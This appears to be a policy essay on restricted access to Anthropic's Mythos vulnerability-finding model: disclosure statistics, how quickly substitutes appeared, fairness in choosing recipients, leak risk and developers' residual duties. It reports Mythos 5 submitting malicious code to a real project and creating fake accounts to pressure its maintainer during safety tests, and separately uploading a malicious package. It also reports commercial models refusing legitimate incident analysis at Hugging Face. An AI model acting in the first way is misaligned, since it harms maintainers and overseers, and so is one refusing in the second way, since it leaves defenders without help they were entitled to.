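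Both measures cover only flaws that somebody eventually fixed and published, so they would miss a growing backlog of unfixed ones. Such a backlog may well exist, since Anthropic said its partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws within about a month, whereas the 13 companies in the study published only about 470 extra flaws a month. The study also can't show whether users installed the fixes.

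### Did attackers lose anything?

The main result on attacks is encouraging. Before the launch, attackers exploited about 1.4% of the Glasswing companies' flaws within a month of publication. After the launch, that share fell by about two thirds relative to the Chinese companies. The share exploited within three months fell by a similar proportion relative to the 26 other companies.

The number of exploited flaws, however, stayed at about 6.5 a month. If attackers use six flaws, the share exploited falls from 2% to 0.7% when companies publish 900 flaws instead of 300. Mosk accepts that the lower share reflects this kind of dilution. The counts rule out a doubling of attacks, but they are too small to rule out a moderate rise or fall.

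There is no sign that tripling the number of published flaws led to a wave of break-ins, which is somewhat reassuring because publishing a flaw tells attackers where to look. Public demonstrations of how to exploit the flaws increased roughly in proportion, so attackers apparently had the means to use them but didn't bother or didn't have time.

The evidence does not show that attackers would ever have found the flaws that Mythos Preview exposed. If they would have, the number of zero-days (flaws already under attack when they become public) should eventually fall. Mosk found no fall by September, but it may be too early to see one, because attackers had probably prepared most of that summer's zero-days before April.

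### The researchers who moved on

One worry about restriction is that outside researchers will lose work and their skills will go to waste. Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers whom vendors had credited with finding flaws in 2024. After the launch, those who had worked only on Glasswing companies' products reported 57% fewer flaws in those products than the comparison predicts, and about two and a half times as many in products from other vendors outside China. They remained as likely to be active in any given month.

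This is good news for people who rely on software from companies that Anthropic left out, because the model's recipients freed experienced researchers to look at other code. But the drop is modest, at about one flaw per person every two years among researchers who had done most of their work on Glasswing products. Some of it may continue a decline that started in 2025.

### Chinese companies as a yardstick

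The largest estimates in the study use Chinese companies to estimate what would have happened without the model, but these companies are smaller than the Glasswing companies and differ in other ways that make the comparison less reliable. The 27 that Mosk identifies by name each published about five flaws a month, compared with 29 at a Glasswing company. Using only those 27 lowers the 120% estimate to about 90%. Five companies, three of them known mainly for routers, account for about two thirds of all the Chinese flaws.

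Chinese law also requires vendors to report flaws to a ministry within two days, and bars researchers from publishing details before a fix exists or sharing them with most organisations abroad. If the authorities had tightened these rules after April, Chinese disclosures would have fallen and Project Glasswing would have looked better than it was. Mosk looked for signs of this. Tighter rules should have pushed more disclosures through bodies outside the vendors' control, but those bodies' share was 63% before the launch and 61% after it. The number of independent researchers credited on Chinese products rose from about 50 a month to 57. However, public data could not reveal any flaws that the authorities kept out of every database.

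The comparison is weakest for attacks. When attackers exploit a flaw in a Chinese product, the first public evidence typically appears 175 days after the flaw is published, compared with the same day for a Glasswing product. Only eight flaws in Chinese products in the sample had known attacks within three months of publication, so a small change in how quickly people notice attacks on Chinese routers could alter the result.

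Chinese companies had AI tools of their own, so the estimates measure Mythos Preview's advantage over those tools. This is the right comparison for a debate about restriction, because defenders denied access to a model usually have other tools.

### The count of fixed flaws

VulnCheck, the security firm that tracks Anthropic's disclosures, reached a much harsher verdict. Its researcher Patrick Garrity counted 37,966 findings by early November, according to Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Only 217 of these, about 0.6%, had been fixed, while 4,866 were with the software's maintainers awaiting a fix. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) calls the totals "a staggering failure" and adds that Anthropic reported 11,813 new findings between 8 September and 2 November but only 15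 new fixes.

The 0.6% is misleading, because most of the 37,966 were never confirmed flaws. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines them as every distinct crash or suspected flaw that Claude produced, "before any triage". The figures for 2 November narrow quickly:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
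| Patched by maintainers, on the dashboard | 629 |
| Marked "fixed" in the ledger | 217 |

The last two rows measure nearly the same thing but differ by a factor of three. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that the 629 includes every flaw for which a maintainer has published a fix, whether or not the maintainer answered the report, while VulnCheck used the ledger's status label. The dashboard is also evidence against the claim that repairs have stalled. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, notes that it showed 421 patched flaws in September, so by this measure maintainers patched another 208 while the ledger gained 15. Anthropic is to blame for the mismatch because it updates the ledger rarely and in bulk.

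Even so, 629 patches for 5,087 reports is only about 12%. Anthropic acknowledges in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it reviewed only about 6,000 of 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities by hand in six months. It has since sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for everything, which moves the checking from a rich company to people who are often volunteers.

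Checking reported flaws can take maintainers a lot of work. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. He examined 34, found that 19 described no vulnerability, and confirmed six as minor. Claude also tends to overstate how severe flaws are. Among flaws that both Claude and maintainers had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers gave 51.3% those ratings.

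VulnCheck sells data about vulnerabilities, as Cornelißen points out, which may explain the tone but doesn't make the numbers wrong.

### Why the two pictures differ

The main reason is that the two counts cover different software. Mosk studied large companies repairing their own products, while VulnCheck counted what Anthropic found in open-source projects that other people maintain. When Microsoft uses the model to find and fix a flaw in Windows, the flaw doesn't appear in Anthropic's records. The Glasswing companies published about 470 extra flaws each month, more than the 442 that VulnCheck could trace to Anthropic in seven months.

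Mosk's data and Anthropic's ledger also include flaws at different stages. A flaw usually enters Mosk's data when its vendor announces a fix, so almost every flaw there already has one. Anthropic's ledger includes flaws as soon as Anthropic reports them or plans to, so a flaw reported last week counts as a failure to repair until someone fixes it.

Resources probably explain much of the remaining difference. Microsoft employs people to test and ship patches, while a volunteer project may have one person working in the evenings. In the race to deploy, m is high for a large vendor and low for a small project, so a head start that is ample for the vendor can be nearly useless to the project. This affects the whole case for restriction because large vendors also run open-source code.

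AI that finds software flaws may eventually fix them too. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to patch six serious flaws under varied conditions. Few of either model's patches fully succeeded. They often blocked only some of the routes an attacker could take, or changed how the program behaved. Stronger models have come out since, so this may already be less of a problem, but in mid-2026 defenders could not safely leave patching to AI alone.

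eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* repeats Anthropic's warning that users may not have received a fix even after the maintainer has published it.

VulnCheck found that attackers had used only two of the 442 flaws, and takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. It could equally mean that defenders fixed the flaws in time. The rise in duplicates in the ledger, from two in September to more than 1,600 in November, is more worrying. Garrity had warned that the longer findings go unreported, the more likely somebody else is to discover them. Some duplicates may be Claude finding the same flaw twice, but if other people account for most of them, attackers can presumably find those flaws too.

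### How soon substitutes appeared

OpenAI introduced GPT-5.5, the closest rival to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic announced its model. Mosk cites a test on 898 real flaws in which Mythos Preview wrote working exploits for 157 and GPT-5.5 for 120. On a US government test of the same skill, Mythos Preview scored 57.2, GPT-5.5 scored 40.7, and GLM-5.2, a leading Chinese open-weight model released in June, scored 21.4. OpenAI gave the less guarded version of GPT-5.5 only to vetted users, so an ordinary criminal gained less from the model's release than one would expect from these scores.

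Open-weight models matter more here because nobody can vet their users. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Barry finds that the best of them, GLM-5.3, performs as well as the best closed models did six or seven months earlier. The UK's AI Security Institute put the gap at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

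In December the institute announced that an open model had caught up with the Mythos line as it stood in June. According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Moonshot released the Kimi model in October and its weights in November, and it matched Mythos 5 on three simulated networks with stronger defences than the institute's earlier ones. Neither model completed the hardest network. Anthropic had forecast that rival models would take six to twelve months, and the Kimi weights came out about five months after that forecast. This was also well before the Stimson Center's date of mid-2027.

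If Mythos 5 is at least as capable as Mythos Preview, the head start that began in April lasted about seven months against anyone able to run the Kimi model. That is shorter than the average of 1.05 years in Commey's baseline. If seven months is treated as an average wait, S is about 1.7, and a fast defender's chance of success in a half-year window falls from 74% to 66%. But if attackers had no equivalent model before the seventh month, the chance was 86%. The restriction did not hinder a state that had already stolen or built one.

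Commey warns against inferring S directly from such figures. A model can match another on a test and still be too expensive to run, and a gang that has the model still needs targets, a way in and somewhere to hide. But prices are falling. In July the institute estimated that one long simulated attack would cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open model.

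Defenders use these substitutes too. After AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July, its staff tried to use commercial models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruders. The models refused because the records contained real attack commands, so the staff finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, an open model, on their own machines. Safeguards obstructed honest work in this case, but one incident can't establish how often that happens.

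By the time open models caught up with Mythos 5, Anthropic had moved its chosen recipients to Mythos 5.2. Each new model gives those recipients another head start of perhaps half a year, so restriction can remain useful as long as open models lag behind. Restricting the older model now does little to stop a skilled attacker, who can use an open model instead, so the remaining reason to restrict it is to stop casual attackers.

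### Measurements that would settle the dispute

Commey lists six quantities that the argument depends on but nobody has measured. The table gives a suggested way to measure each and shows which side a high figure would support.

| Quantity | How to measure it | A high figure favours |
|---|---|---|
| Time until skilled attackers have an adequate substitute | Date the first real attacks made with a comparable model | Restriction |
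| Time and cost for excluded defenders to get one | Ask refused applicants what they used instead, and when | Wider access |
| Time from getting the model to installing protection | Check machines in use, separately for large vendors and small projects | Wider access, or more help with repairs |
| Number of casual attackers that a public release creates, and the harm they do | Compare attacks before and after powerful open-weight releases | Restriction |
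| Extra repairs from a larger group of defenders | Count installed fixes as access widens | Wider access |
| Honest work that safeguards block | Log refusals and the time needed to get an exception | Wider access for verified defenders |

The release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November offers an early test of whether restriction holds back casual attackers. If it had been stopping many unskilled people, break-ins by people who had never shown such skill should rise in the following months, especially at small organisations that are slow to repair their systems. If these break-ins don't rise much, one of the strongest arguments against open release becomes weaker. Investigators would have to allow for other new models and for the time it takes to notice an attack.

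Anthropic could supply better evidence than any of this. Much of the difficulty in Mosk's study arises because Anthropic chose the recipients by hand and kept most of their names private. It could give independent researchers the full list and the date each organisation gained access. When more applicants qualify than it can admit at once, it could admit them in random order so that researchers could compare the early and late groups. The researchers would need to count break-ins as well as repaired flaws, and to follow both groups for more than a year, because a fall in zero-days would take at least that long to show.

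## Whether recipients are chosen fairly

Admitting qualified applicants in random order would help researchers, and some philosophers would call it the fairest way to choose. Others would find it absurd to draw lots between a company whose software runs on billions of phones and a firm with a dozen customers. Anthropic chose its first Glasswing recipients by hand. Whether it chose fairly depends on which principle it followed and whether the organisations it passed over could find out what that principle was.

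### Four applicants and five principles

Doctors faced this kind of choice long before AI companies did. In the early 1960s, a kidney centre in Seattle had far more patients than dialysis machines. Doctors decided who was medically suitable, and a committee of local citizens then chose among those patients, considering factors such as income, marriage and churchgoing. Critics complained that the committee favoured the people who most resembled its own members.

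Writers on medical rationing have since defended better principles, and a gatekeeper could borrow several of them. Suppose four organisations apply to use a restricted model:

- a browser maker with two billion users;
- three volunteers who maintain a free file-compression program, which companies have built into products with a billion users;
- a network of 40 hospitals in a poor country, with two security staff;
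- a state agency that protects its country's ministries and power grid, and also breaks into the phones of journalists and opposition politicians.

| Principle | Browser maker | Volunteers | Hospitals | State agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most people protected: access goes where it prevents the most harm | 1st | 2nd | 4th | 3rd |
| Greatest need: access goes to whoever is worst off without it | 4th | 2nd | 1st | 3rd |
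| Proven trustworthiness: access goes to whoever is least likely to misuse or lose it | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
| Equal chance: all who qualify enter a lottery | Equal | Equal | Equal | Equal, if it qualifies |
| Fair procedure: the gatekeeper gives public reasons that applicants can challenge | Depends on the reasons | Depends on the reasons | Depends on the reasons | Probably last |

The gatekeeper should count only the protection that access adds, so the number of users alone can mislead. Suppose the browser maker would repair half its serious flaws in time without the model and three quarters with it. Across two billion users, that gain is equivalent to fully protecting 500 million people. If access raises the share that the volunteers repair in time from 5% to 30%, the gain across their one billion users is equivalent to fully protecting 250 million. But if the gatekeeper also pays an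 engineer to help the volunteers, and they repair 60% in time, their gain rises to 550 million, more than the browser maker's.

Anthropic's published reasoning comes closest to this principle. In June it wrote that, for all its new recipients, a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. It estimated that an attack might affect 100 million people. By that measure, a company with excellent security and money for other tools scores as high as one with neither.

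Choosing recipients by need would favour the hospitals, since an attack can stop operations and they can't hire more experts. But two overworked staff may be unable to act on a list of 400 flaws, so a gatekeeper that chose by need would have to send people as well as the model.

Trustworthiness covers both an applicant's intentions and its ability to keep others out. The state agency would probably guard its logins better than the hospitals would, but it is the only applicant likely to use the model against innocent people. The volunteers mean well but may not know each other's real names. In 2024, a contributor to the compression tool xz turned out to have planted a back door in it after spending about two years winning the maintainer's trust. Ranking applicants by trustworthiness also favours the rich, because audits and security teams cost money. It is fairer to set a minimum standard,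 help poor applicants meet it, and use other principles to choose among those that qualify.

The philosopher John Taurek argued in 1977 that if a drug could save either one person or five others, it would be fair to toss a coin. Few people would apply this to software, since a lottery for one place among the four applicants would leave the browser's users waiting three times out of four. A lottery makes more sense among applicants with similar claims, such as 300 hospital networks competing for 20 places.

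The state agency has real but imperfect parallels. The Decoder's *White House briefed Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI* reported that the NSA was using Mythos while the government was still discussing how to review such models. Anthropic had refused to let its products be used for domestic surveillance, according to Defense One (2026). A ban on certain uses lets an agency defend a power grid without helping it spy, but enforcing the ban requires someone who can check what the agency does, and an agency that spies on critics has a strong reason to prevent that.

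### Reasons a refused applicant could accept

Norman Daniels, a philosopher, and James Sabin, a psychiatrist, began from the fact that reasonable people will go on disagreeing about principles like these. They were writing in the late 1990s about American health insurers that refused to pay for treatments. Their proposal, "accountability for reasonableness", has four conditions:

1. The insurer publishes its decisions and the grounds for them.
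2. Fair-minded people would accept those grounds as relevant to meeting patients' needs with limited means.
3. Patients can appeal, and the insurer revises its rules when new evidence or arguments appear.
4. Somebody enforces the other three conditions.

Publicity, appeal and enforcement resemble what a clinic could reasonably demand of a public agency. The relevance condition also limits which reasons count. If a developer refuses a hospital access because it can't verify who would use the hospital's logins, the hospital may be disappointed, but it can see that the reason bears on safety. It has no such grounds for accepting "you are not one of our customers". The state agency does badly under this condition because the journalists it spies on are among the people affected, and no fair-minded journalist would accept a reason for giving it unrestricted use.

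The proposal has two weaknesses. A clever gatekeeper can find a relevant-sounding reason for almost any decision, and the proposal was designed for people who share a pool of money. An insurer's members all gain when it spends carefully, so each has some reason to accept a refusal. A hospital in Kenya shares no such pool with Anthropic's customers. If the hospital has to wait for access, the gatekeeper owes it a reason that appeals to the safety of its own patients.

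### How access differs from an organ

A developer with enough computing power can give ten more hospitals access to a model without taking it from anyone, whereas a surgeon who gives a kidney to one patient denies it to another. The risk of adding a hospital falls mainly on strangers, because each recipient is one more place where someone can steal or lend a login. To justify refusing a hospital, the developer therefore has to argue that admitting it would put too many other people at risk, since it can't claim that somebody else needed the place more.

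That risk grows quickly with numbers. If each of n recipients has a chance q of a leak in a year, and the leaks are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − q)^n.

Nobody has published a measured value for q, so the figures here are only illustrative.

| Recipients | Chance of a leak if q is 0.5% | Expected leaks if q is 0.5% | Chance of a leak if q is 0.125% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 22% | 0.25 | 6% |
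| 200 | 63% | 1 | 22% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 5 | 71% |

A developer can thus admit four times as many recipients at the same overall risk if it makes each one a quarter as likely to leak. This eventually becomes infeasible as the number of recipients grows. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced security tools. With 100,000 recipients, keeping the yearly chance of a leak at 22% would require each to leak no more than about once in 400,000 years.

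The chance of at least one leak matters most when a single leak would be permanent, such as the theft of the model's weights. Later recipients then add less to that chance than earlier ones, because somebody may already have leaked. If each recipient has a 0.5% chance of leaking, the 51st adds 0.39 percentage points and the 201st adds 0.18. When the provider can shut off a stolen login, each leak does its own limited damage, so the expected number of leaks is the better measure, and every recipient adds the same amount to it.

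Leaks are not independent if many recipients rely on the same contractor or login system. In the extreme case, where 200 recipients all leak together or not at all, the yearly chance of a leak falls to 0.5%, but any leak involves all 200 at once. Attackers who fail at one recipient may also try the next, while a publicised leak may lead other recipients to tighten their security.

Recipients also differ in risk, so refusing one careless applicant can protect people better than refusing dozens of careful ones. If 49 recipients each have a 0.1% chance of failure and one has a 20% chance, the chance that at least one fails is about 24%. Refusing the riskiest one cuts it to about 5%.

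A trustworthy recipient can cause harm without leaking anything. In July, during security tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept it. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), the institute says nobody was harmed but calls the incident serious. Vetting the institute's staff would not have prevented it.

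### Safer kinds of help

A developer can help defend a hospital without giving it the model. It can run scans for others, as Anthropic does for business customers who can't prompt Mythos themselves, or it can pay for repairs and share them. If 150 of 200 organisations received scans and only 50 used the model directly, the illustrative chance of a leaked login would fall from 63% back to 22%, and all 200 would still get some help.

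The four applicants would each need a different arrangement. The browser maker can use the model directly. The volunteers may be better off with a scan and a paid engineer, since a scan alone adds to their backlog of reports. The hospitals own little of the code in their imported equipment, so scanning their own code would miss most of the danger. A vetted testing firm could examine their network and help with repairs. The state agency could have scans of code written by its own staff, on condition that flaws in shared components also go to the people who maintain them. Otherwise it might keep those flaws secret and use them against its critics.

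These arrangements reduce the conflict between fairness and safety but don't remove it. A scan report lists ways to break into the customer's systems, so it needs protecting too, and the customer has to let the provider inspect those systems. Some applicants also need the model itself, such as a safety institute testing how it responds to a determined attacker.

### Who was left out, and on what grounds

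A refusal is based on security when something about the applicant makes them more likely to misuse or lose the model. A commercial refusal protects the seller's income or its lead over competitors. A refusal based on nationality depends on the applicant's country, regardless of what the applicant has done. These grounds can overlap. Anthropic's ban on Chinese-controlled companies is based on country, but it also has some basis in security because those companies are legally required to report flaws to the state.

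Independent security researchers had no way to get access to Mythos Preview at launch. The most likely explanation is security, since a company can vouch for its employees and discipline them, but nobody can do either for a freelancer. That was a better reason to check individuals more slowly than to give them no way to apply, as Anthropic's later programme for individuals showed.

Nobody has shown that Anthropic refused anyone access in order to protect its business. It admitted Google, which builds competing models, and this is evidence against such a motive. Commercial considerations could still have affected who was invited first, and price can exclude volunteers even if nobody refuses them.

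Nationality delayed access to Anthropic's Mythos model for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. In June ENISA had only an offer, although press reports counted it as a recipient. Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* quoted a source who said ENISA and Anthropic still had to agree terms for secure access. According to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*, one issue was how far Anthropic could reach into EU systems when European bodies used the model. The US then issued an order against foreign access. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency to meet Anthropic under a US export cloud* observed that the order restricted exactly what Anthropic had offered.

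Some early users, including Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos, kept access to Mythos Preview during the shutdown. Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, concluded that the export rule, rather than merit, determined who kept access. After the government lifted the order, Mythos 5 remained limited to approved US organisations, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, got Mythos 5 in September, but not the newer Mythos 5.1.

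American policy may not explain the whole delay. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reported that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and that ENISA had it within about a week. Newman's *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (2026) adds that ENISA already had OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber. The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic, because the June order had complicated its talks.

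ENISA also had political backing. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament wrote to the Commission calling for ENISA to get access, and in August the EU's rules for the most capable models became enforceable. The Commission has not said whether this pressure made a difference. If it did, bargaining power helped decide who got access, and the hospitals in the example have very little of it.

The UK institute had tested Anthropic's earlier models before release. Citing the Financial Times, Kelly (2026) reports in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that Anthropic launched the model on 1 September without giving the institute access, although similar American bodies had it. In its announcement, Anthropic limited the model to a set of US organisations and said it was working with the government to add international partners.

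A reason emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until US agencies had tested them. In *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), a senior official said the aim was to secure American systems first. The official added that the developers were American companies and that the government had done the same with every earlier frontier model. This last claim is hard to reconcile with the institute's earlier tests, unless American testers had always finished first. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) also connects the request with models outside the Mythos line, namely Claude Opus 5.5 and two OpenAI models launched that week.

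The government dropped the request after 17 days. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which carried the Telegraph's report of the news, does not say whether the institute then received Mythos 5.1. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute has no legal power to make a company share a model and depends on goodwill.

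A government may put its own residents first to some extent, and Britain would presumably do the same. This is a reasonable defence of giving American power companies a model before British ones, but not of excluding a tester, because a weakness that the institute finds in a model's safeguards can be repaired for American users too. The institute's accident in July might have been a security reason for caution, but no published explanation mentions it. Anthropic's own tests of Mythos 5 had also gone wrong, when the model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

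The case of African institutions is the least clear. Gorsky (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity*, found no African government, network operator or university among the members of Glasswing. The paper gets some details wrong, dating the restricted release to autumn 2025 and counting ENISA as a member before it was one. Its finding also covers only publicly named recipients, and Anthropic never named most of the roughly 200.

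If Gorsky is right, the reason may still have been Anthropic's selection criteria rather than nationality. Anthropic looked for organisations whose failure could harm enormous numbers of people, and required them to meet its security standards. Both criteria are harder to meet in a country with few security specialists, and Gorsky cites 2023 estimates of 8,352 in Nigeria and 482,985 in the United States. The criteria can therefore exclude most of Africa without mentioning it. Substitutes are also scarcer there. Africa has less than 1% of the world's data-centre capacity, so downloading a large open model is of little use to most of its hospitals.

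### Do outsiders benefit anyway?

Defenders of the selection can reply that outsiders didn't need access because they receive the repairs. When the browser maker fixes a flaw, a nurse in Addis Ababa can install the same update as a banker in New York. Mosk's finding that experienced outside researchers moved on to other companies' products suggests a further benefit. This reply is largely right for widely used software that updates itself, and it justifies giving the browser maker direct access before the hospitals.

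Restricted access protects users less well when the makers of their software were left out. Gorsky cites an estimate that Huawei built about 70% of Africa's 4G networks. Huawei is a Chinese company, so Anthropic's terms kept it from using Mythos to search its own code. African networks still gain when somebody repairs the open-source components in Huawei's equipment, and Huawei has other AI tools, but these networks miss the main benefit a Cisco customer gets. African governments chose these suppliers years earlier, mostly for price and financing, when no one could have known the choice would affect access to an AI model.

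Repairs also protect only the machines they are installed on. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) suggest in *Sovereign by necessity?* that AI may already be finding flaws faster than organisations can fix them, and note that basic failings such as unpatched systems still account for most successful break-ins. A published repair shows attackers where the flaw was, so a hospital that takes a year to install it could be worse off in the meantime than if nobody had found the flaw. Mosk's data show no general wave of such attacks, but few hospitals in poor countries have the staff to notice an attack.

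Some threats don't depend on flaws in shared software. Gorsky describes criminals using forged documents and artificial faces to get past the identity checks of African mobile-money services. A browser update can't stop this kind of fraud. The reply is therefore a good reason to give some outsiders repairs instead of access, but the gatekeeper has to check that the repairs reach them and offer other help where they don't.

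### What criteria and lists would reveal

If the criteria were published, the hospital network would know whether it was too small, too insecure or never considered. It could fix a weak login system, or argue that a rule about size leaves out how badly its patients would suffer. Outsiders could also see whether a criterion such as "essential infrastructure" meant the same thing in Nairobi as in Ohio.

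A list of recipients would let outsiders compare the selection criteria with the results. It should give each recipient's country, sector, date of admission and business ties to the developer, and show whether the recipient uses the model directly or receives scans. Such a list could have settled Gorsky's claim about Africa quickly, and would have shown in June that ENISA had been offered access but did not have the model. If existing customers were consistently admitted earlier than equally important organisations that weren't customers, that would lend some support to the suspicion of commercial favouritism.

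A public list of recipients would tell attackers whom to target, which is a good reason to keep some names private for a while, though Anthropic itself announced its most prominent recipients. Anthropic could immediately publish totals by country and sector and let an independent auditor see the names. It could also publish a hash of each entry, as it already does for software flaws, and reveal the names a year later. It would need to add a secret random string to each entry before hashing it, or anyone could identify a recipient by hashing the names of likely companies.

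However, a list of successful applicants can't show bias by itself. Suppose it contains 60 American hospitals and three African ones. If only five African hospitals applied, most were accepted, and the developer should advertise the programme more widely. If 300 applied and met the same security standard, the developer would have to explain why it refused 297 of them. To tell these cases apart, outsiders would need the number of applications and refusals from each country, and whether each refusal was based on security, commerce, nationality or lack of capacity.

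## What a developer still owes after granting access

Suppose a developer chooses fairly who gets access to its model, and one recipient, a security-testing firm, uses it to rob a client's competitor. The developer may feel that the firm alone is responsible, just as a shop that sells a kitchen knife to an apparently sane adult doesn't have to answer for the stabbing. On the opposing view, a developer that hosts its model still has some responsibility because it can monitor use and cut off access, like a car-hire company that can track its cars and stop their engines remotely.

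A developer's retained responsibility is what it still owes others after granting access to a model. People disagree about whether this responsibility passes to the recipient with the model or lasts as long as the developer can still do something about the harm.

### Responsibility and control

The shop is innocent largely because it couldn't have known about the stabbing or stopped it. A developer that hosts its model can often detect misuse and stop it. Besides logging use and cutting off a user, as Toh and Jain point out, it can update the safeguards, investigate abuse and retire the model. The developer also created the danger and is paid for the service, so it has more reason to act than a passer-by.

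A developer that hands over the weights loses all these powers over that copy, so its duty falls almost entirely on the decision to transfer them. It has to put into that one choice the care that a host can spread over years, and it should assume that it will never be able to correct a mistake. It would be odd if losing these powers reduced the developer's duties, since anyone could then escape a duty by throwing away the means of performing it.

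Many real arrangements lie in between. US national security agencies have used a special version of Claude, called Claude Gov, since March 2025, through platforms run by Anthropic's partners. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) says Anthropic can do little about how they use it. A safeguard scores each prompt for risk, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the safeguard can't intervene. The limits on military use are only contractual, and Anthropic can't directly see how the military uses the model.

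| Arrangement | What the developer can see | What it can stop | Where its duty mainly falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted by the developer | Logs of use | A request, a user or the whole service | Watching and responding |
| Claude Gov | Very little | Mainly the supply of new versions | Testing, and terms agreed beforehand |
| Gated download | Who received a copy | Further copies | Choosing the recipient |
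| Open weights | Almost nothing | Nothing | Deciding whether to publish |

### Seven duties and their limits

A developer's first duty is to screen recipients, because a check is least burdensome before any damage is possible. It has to repeat the check, since a competitor can buy a trusted firm and a coup can replace a trusted government. No check can rule out every betrayal, so a developer that checked carefully and was still deceived has not failed in this duty.

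The developer also has to set terms of use. It isn't fair to blame a recipient for breaking a rule that nobody stated, and clear terms make it easier to cut off a recipient without an argument about whether the use was forbidden. The terms should concern the dangers of the model. A developer that used them to stop recipients from criticising it, or from buying a rival's product, would be abusing its position.

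The host has a duty to monitor because it may be the only party able to see a pattern across accounts. Ten small requests from ten accounts may look innocent individually but alarming together. Monitoring is limited by privacy and by false positives. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 accounts are misusing a model, and that a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 2% of the honest accounts. It will flag 90 guilty accounts and 1,998 innocent ones, so about 96% of the flagged accounts will have done nothing wrong. The same problem arises whenever misuse is rare.

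A flag on an account is a reason to look closer, but seldom a reason to end access at once. The developer must withdraw access when it has good evidence of serious misuse, because continuing the service would then help the wrongdoer. It can first limit what the account may do, or pause it and ask for an explanation. If a hospital is using the model to fight off an intruder, the developer should think hard before cutting the hospital off because it filed a form late.

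Developers also learn things that other people need to know. If a developer's logs show that someone has been mapping a clinic's network, the developer should warn the clinic that day. Recipients need warnings about the model itself, too. After Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real project during the British institute's tests, anyone else about to run similar tests had a strong claim to be told. But a public warning can help attackers, so the people who can fix the problem should usually hear first.

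Reporting differs from warning because its purpose is to let someone judge the developer. A regulator that learns of a misuse three months late, from a newspaper, can't assess how the developer handled it. The developer may leave out recipients' secrets and hold back details during an investigation, but it shouldn't be the only one to decide how long that lasts. (Some of these reports are legal duties, which vary from place to place.)

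Lastly, the developer should help repair the harm in proportion to its part in it. Making a developer pay for everything because of one small mistake would be unfair. But even a blameless developer should hand over the relevant logs, since this takes little effort and the victim may have no other way to find out what was stolen.

### Causing, contributing and being linked

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, include a standard for how much a business owes when someone else does the damage. They aren't legally binding on companies, and they cover only human rights, so they apply to a patient's privacy or health but not to a bank's lost profits.

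The principles separate three ways in which a business can be involved in a harm.

| Involvement | Example | What the business should do |
|---|---|---|
| It causes the harm | The developer's own staff use the model to read patients' records | Stop, and make good the harm |
| It contributes to the harm | The developer goes on serving a recipient despite clear signs of theft | Stop contributing, press the recipient to stop, and help make good the harm |
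| Its product is directly linked to the harm | A carefully vetted recipient misuses the model without warning | Press the recipient to stop, and consider ending the relationship |

To press the recipient, a business needs what the principles call leverage, the ability to change the conduct of whoever is doing the harm. A business with too little leverage should try to get more, for instance by acting together with other suppliers. If its product is only linked to the harm, it has no duty to pay to repair the harm, though it may choose to help.

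In 2017 the UN human rights office advised that a bank may eventually go from being linked to a client's abuses to contributing to them if it knows about the abuses and, over time, takes no reasonable steps to address them. The same reasoning applies to a developer that leaves misuse alerts unread.

If a water company lets 40 employees share one login to an AI model, and a former employee uses it to steal customers' data, the former employee causes the harm and the company contributes to it through carelessness. If the developer required separate logins and checked for them, it is only linked to the theft through its model. If it noticed the shared login and did nothing, or built a service that couldn't detect the sharing, it contributed too. The unauthorised use of Mythos Preview in April 2026 raised the question of the developer's responsibility in a real case.

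The case of the testing firm that robs a competitor is easier at first, because a deliberate deceiver takes most of the blame. The developer is hard to fault on the day of the first odd request, but much easier to fault three weeks and several alerts later.

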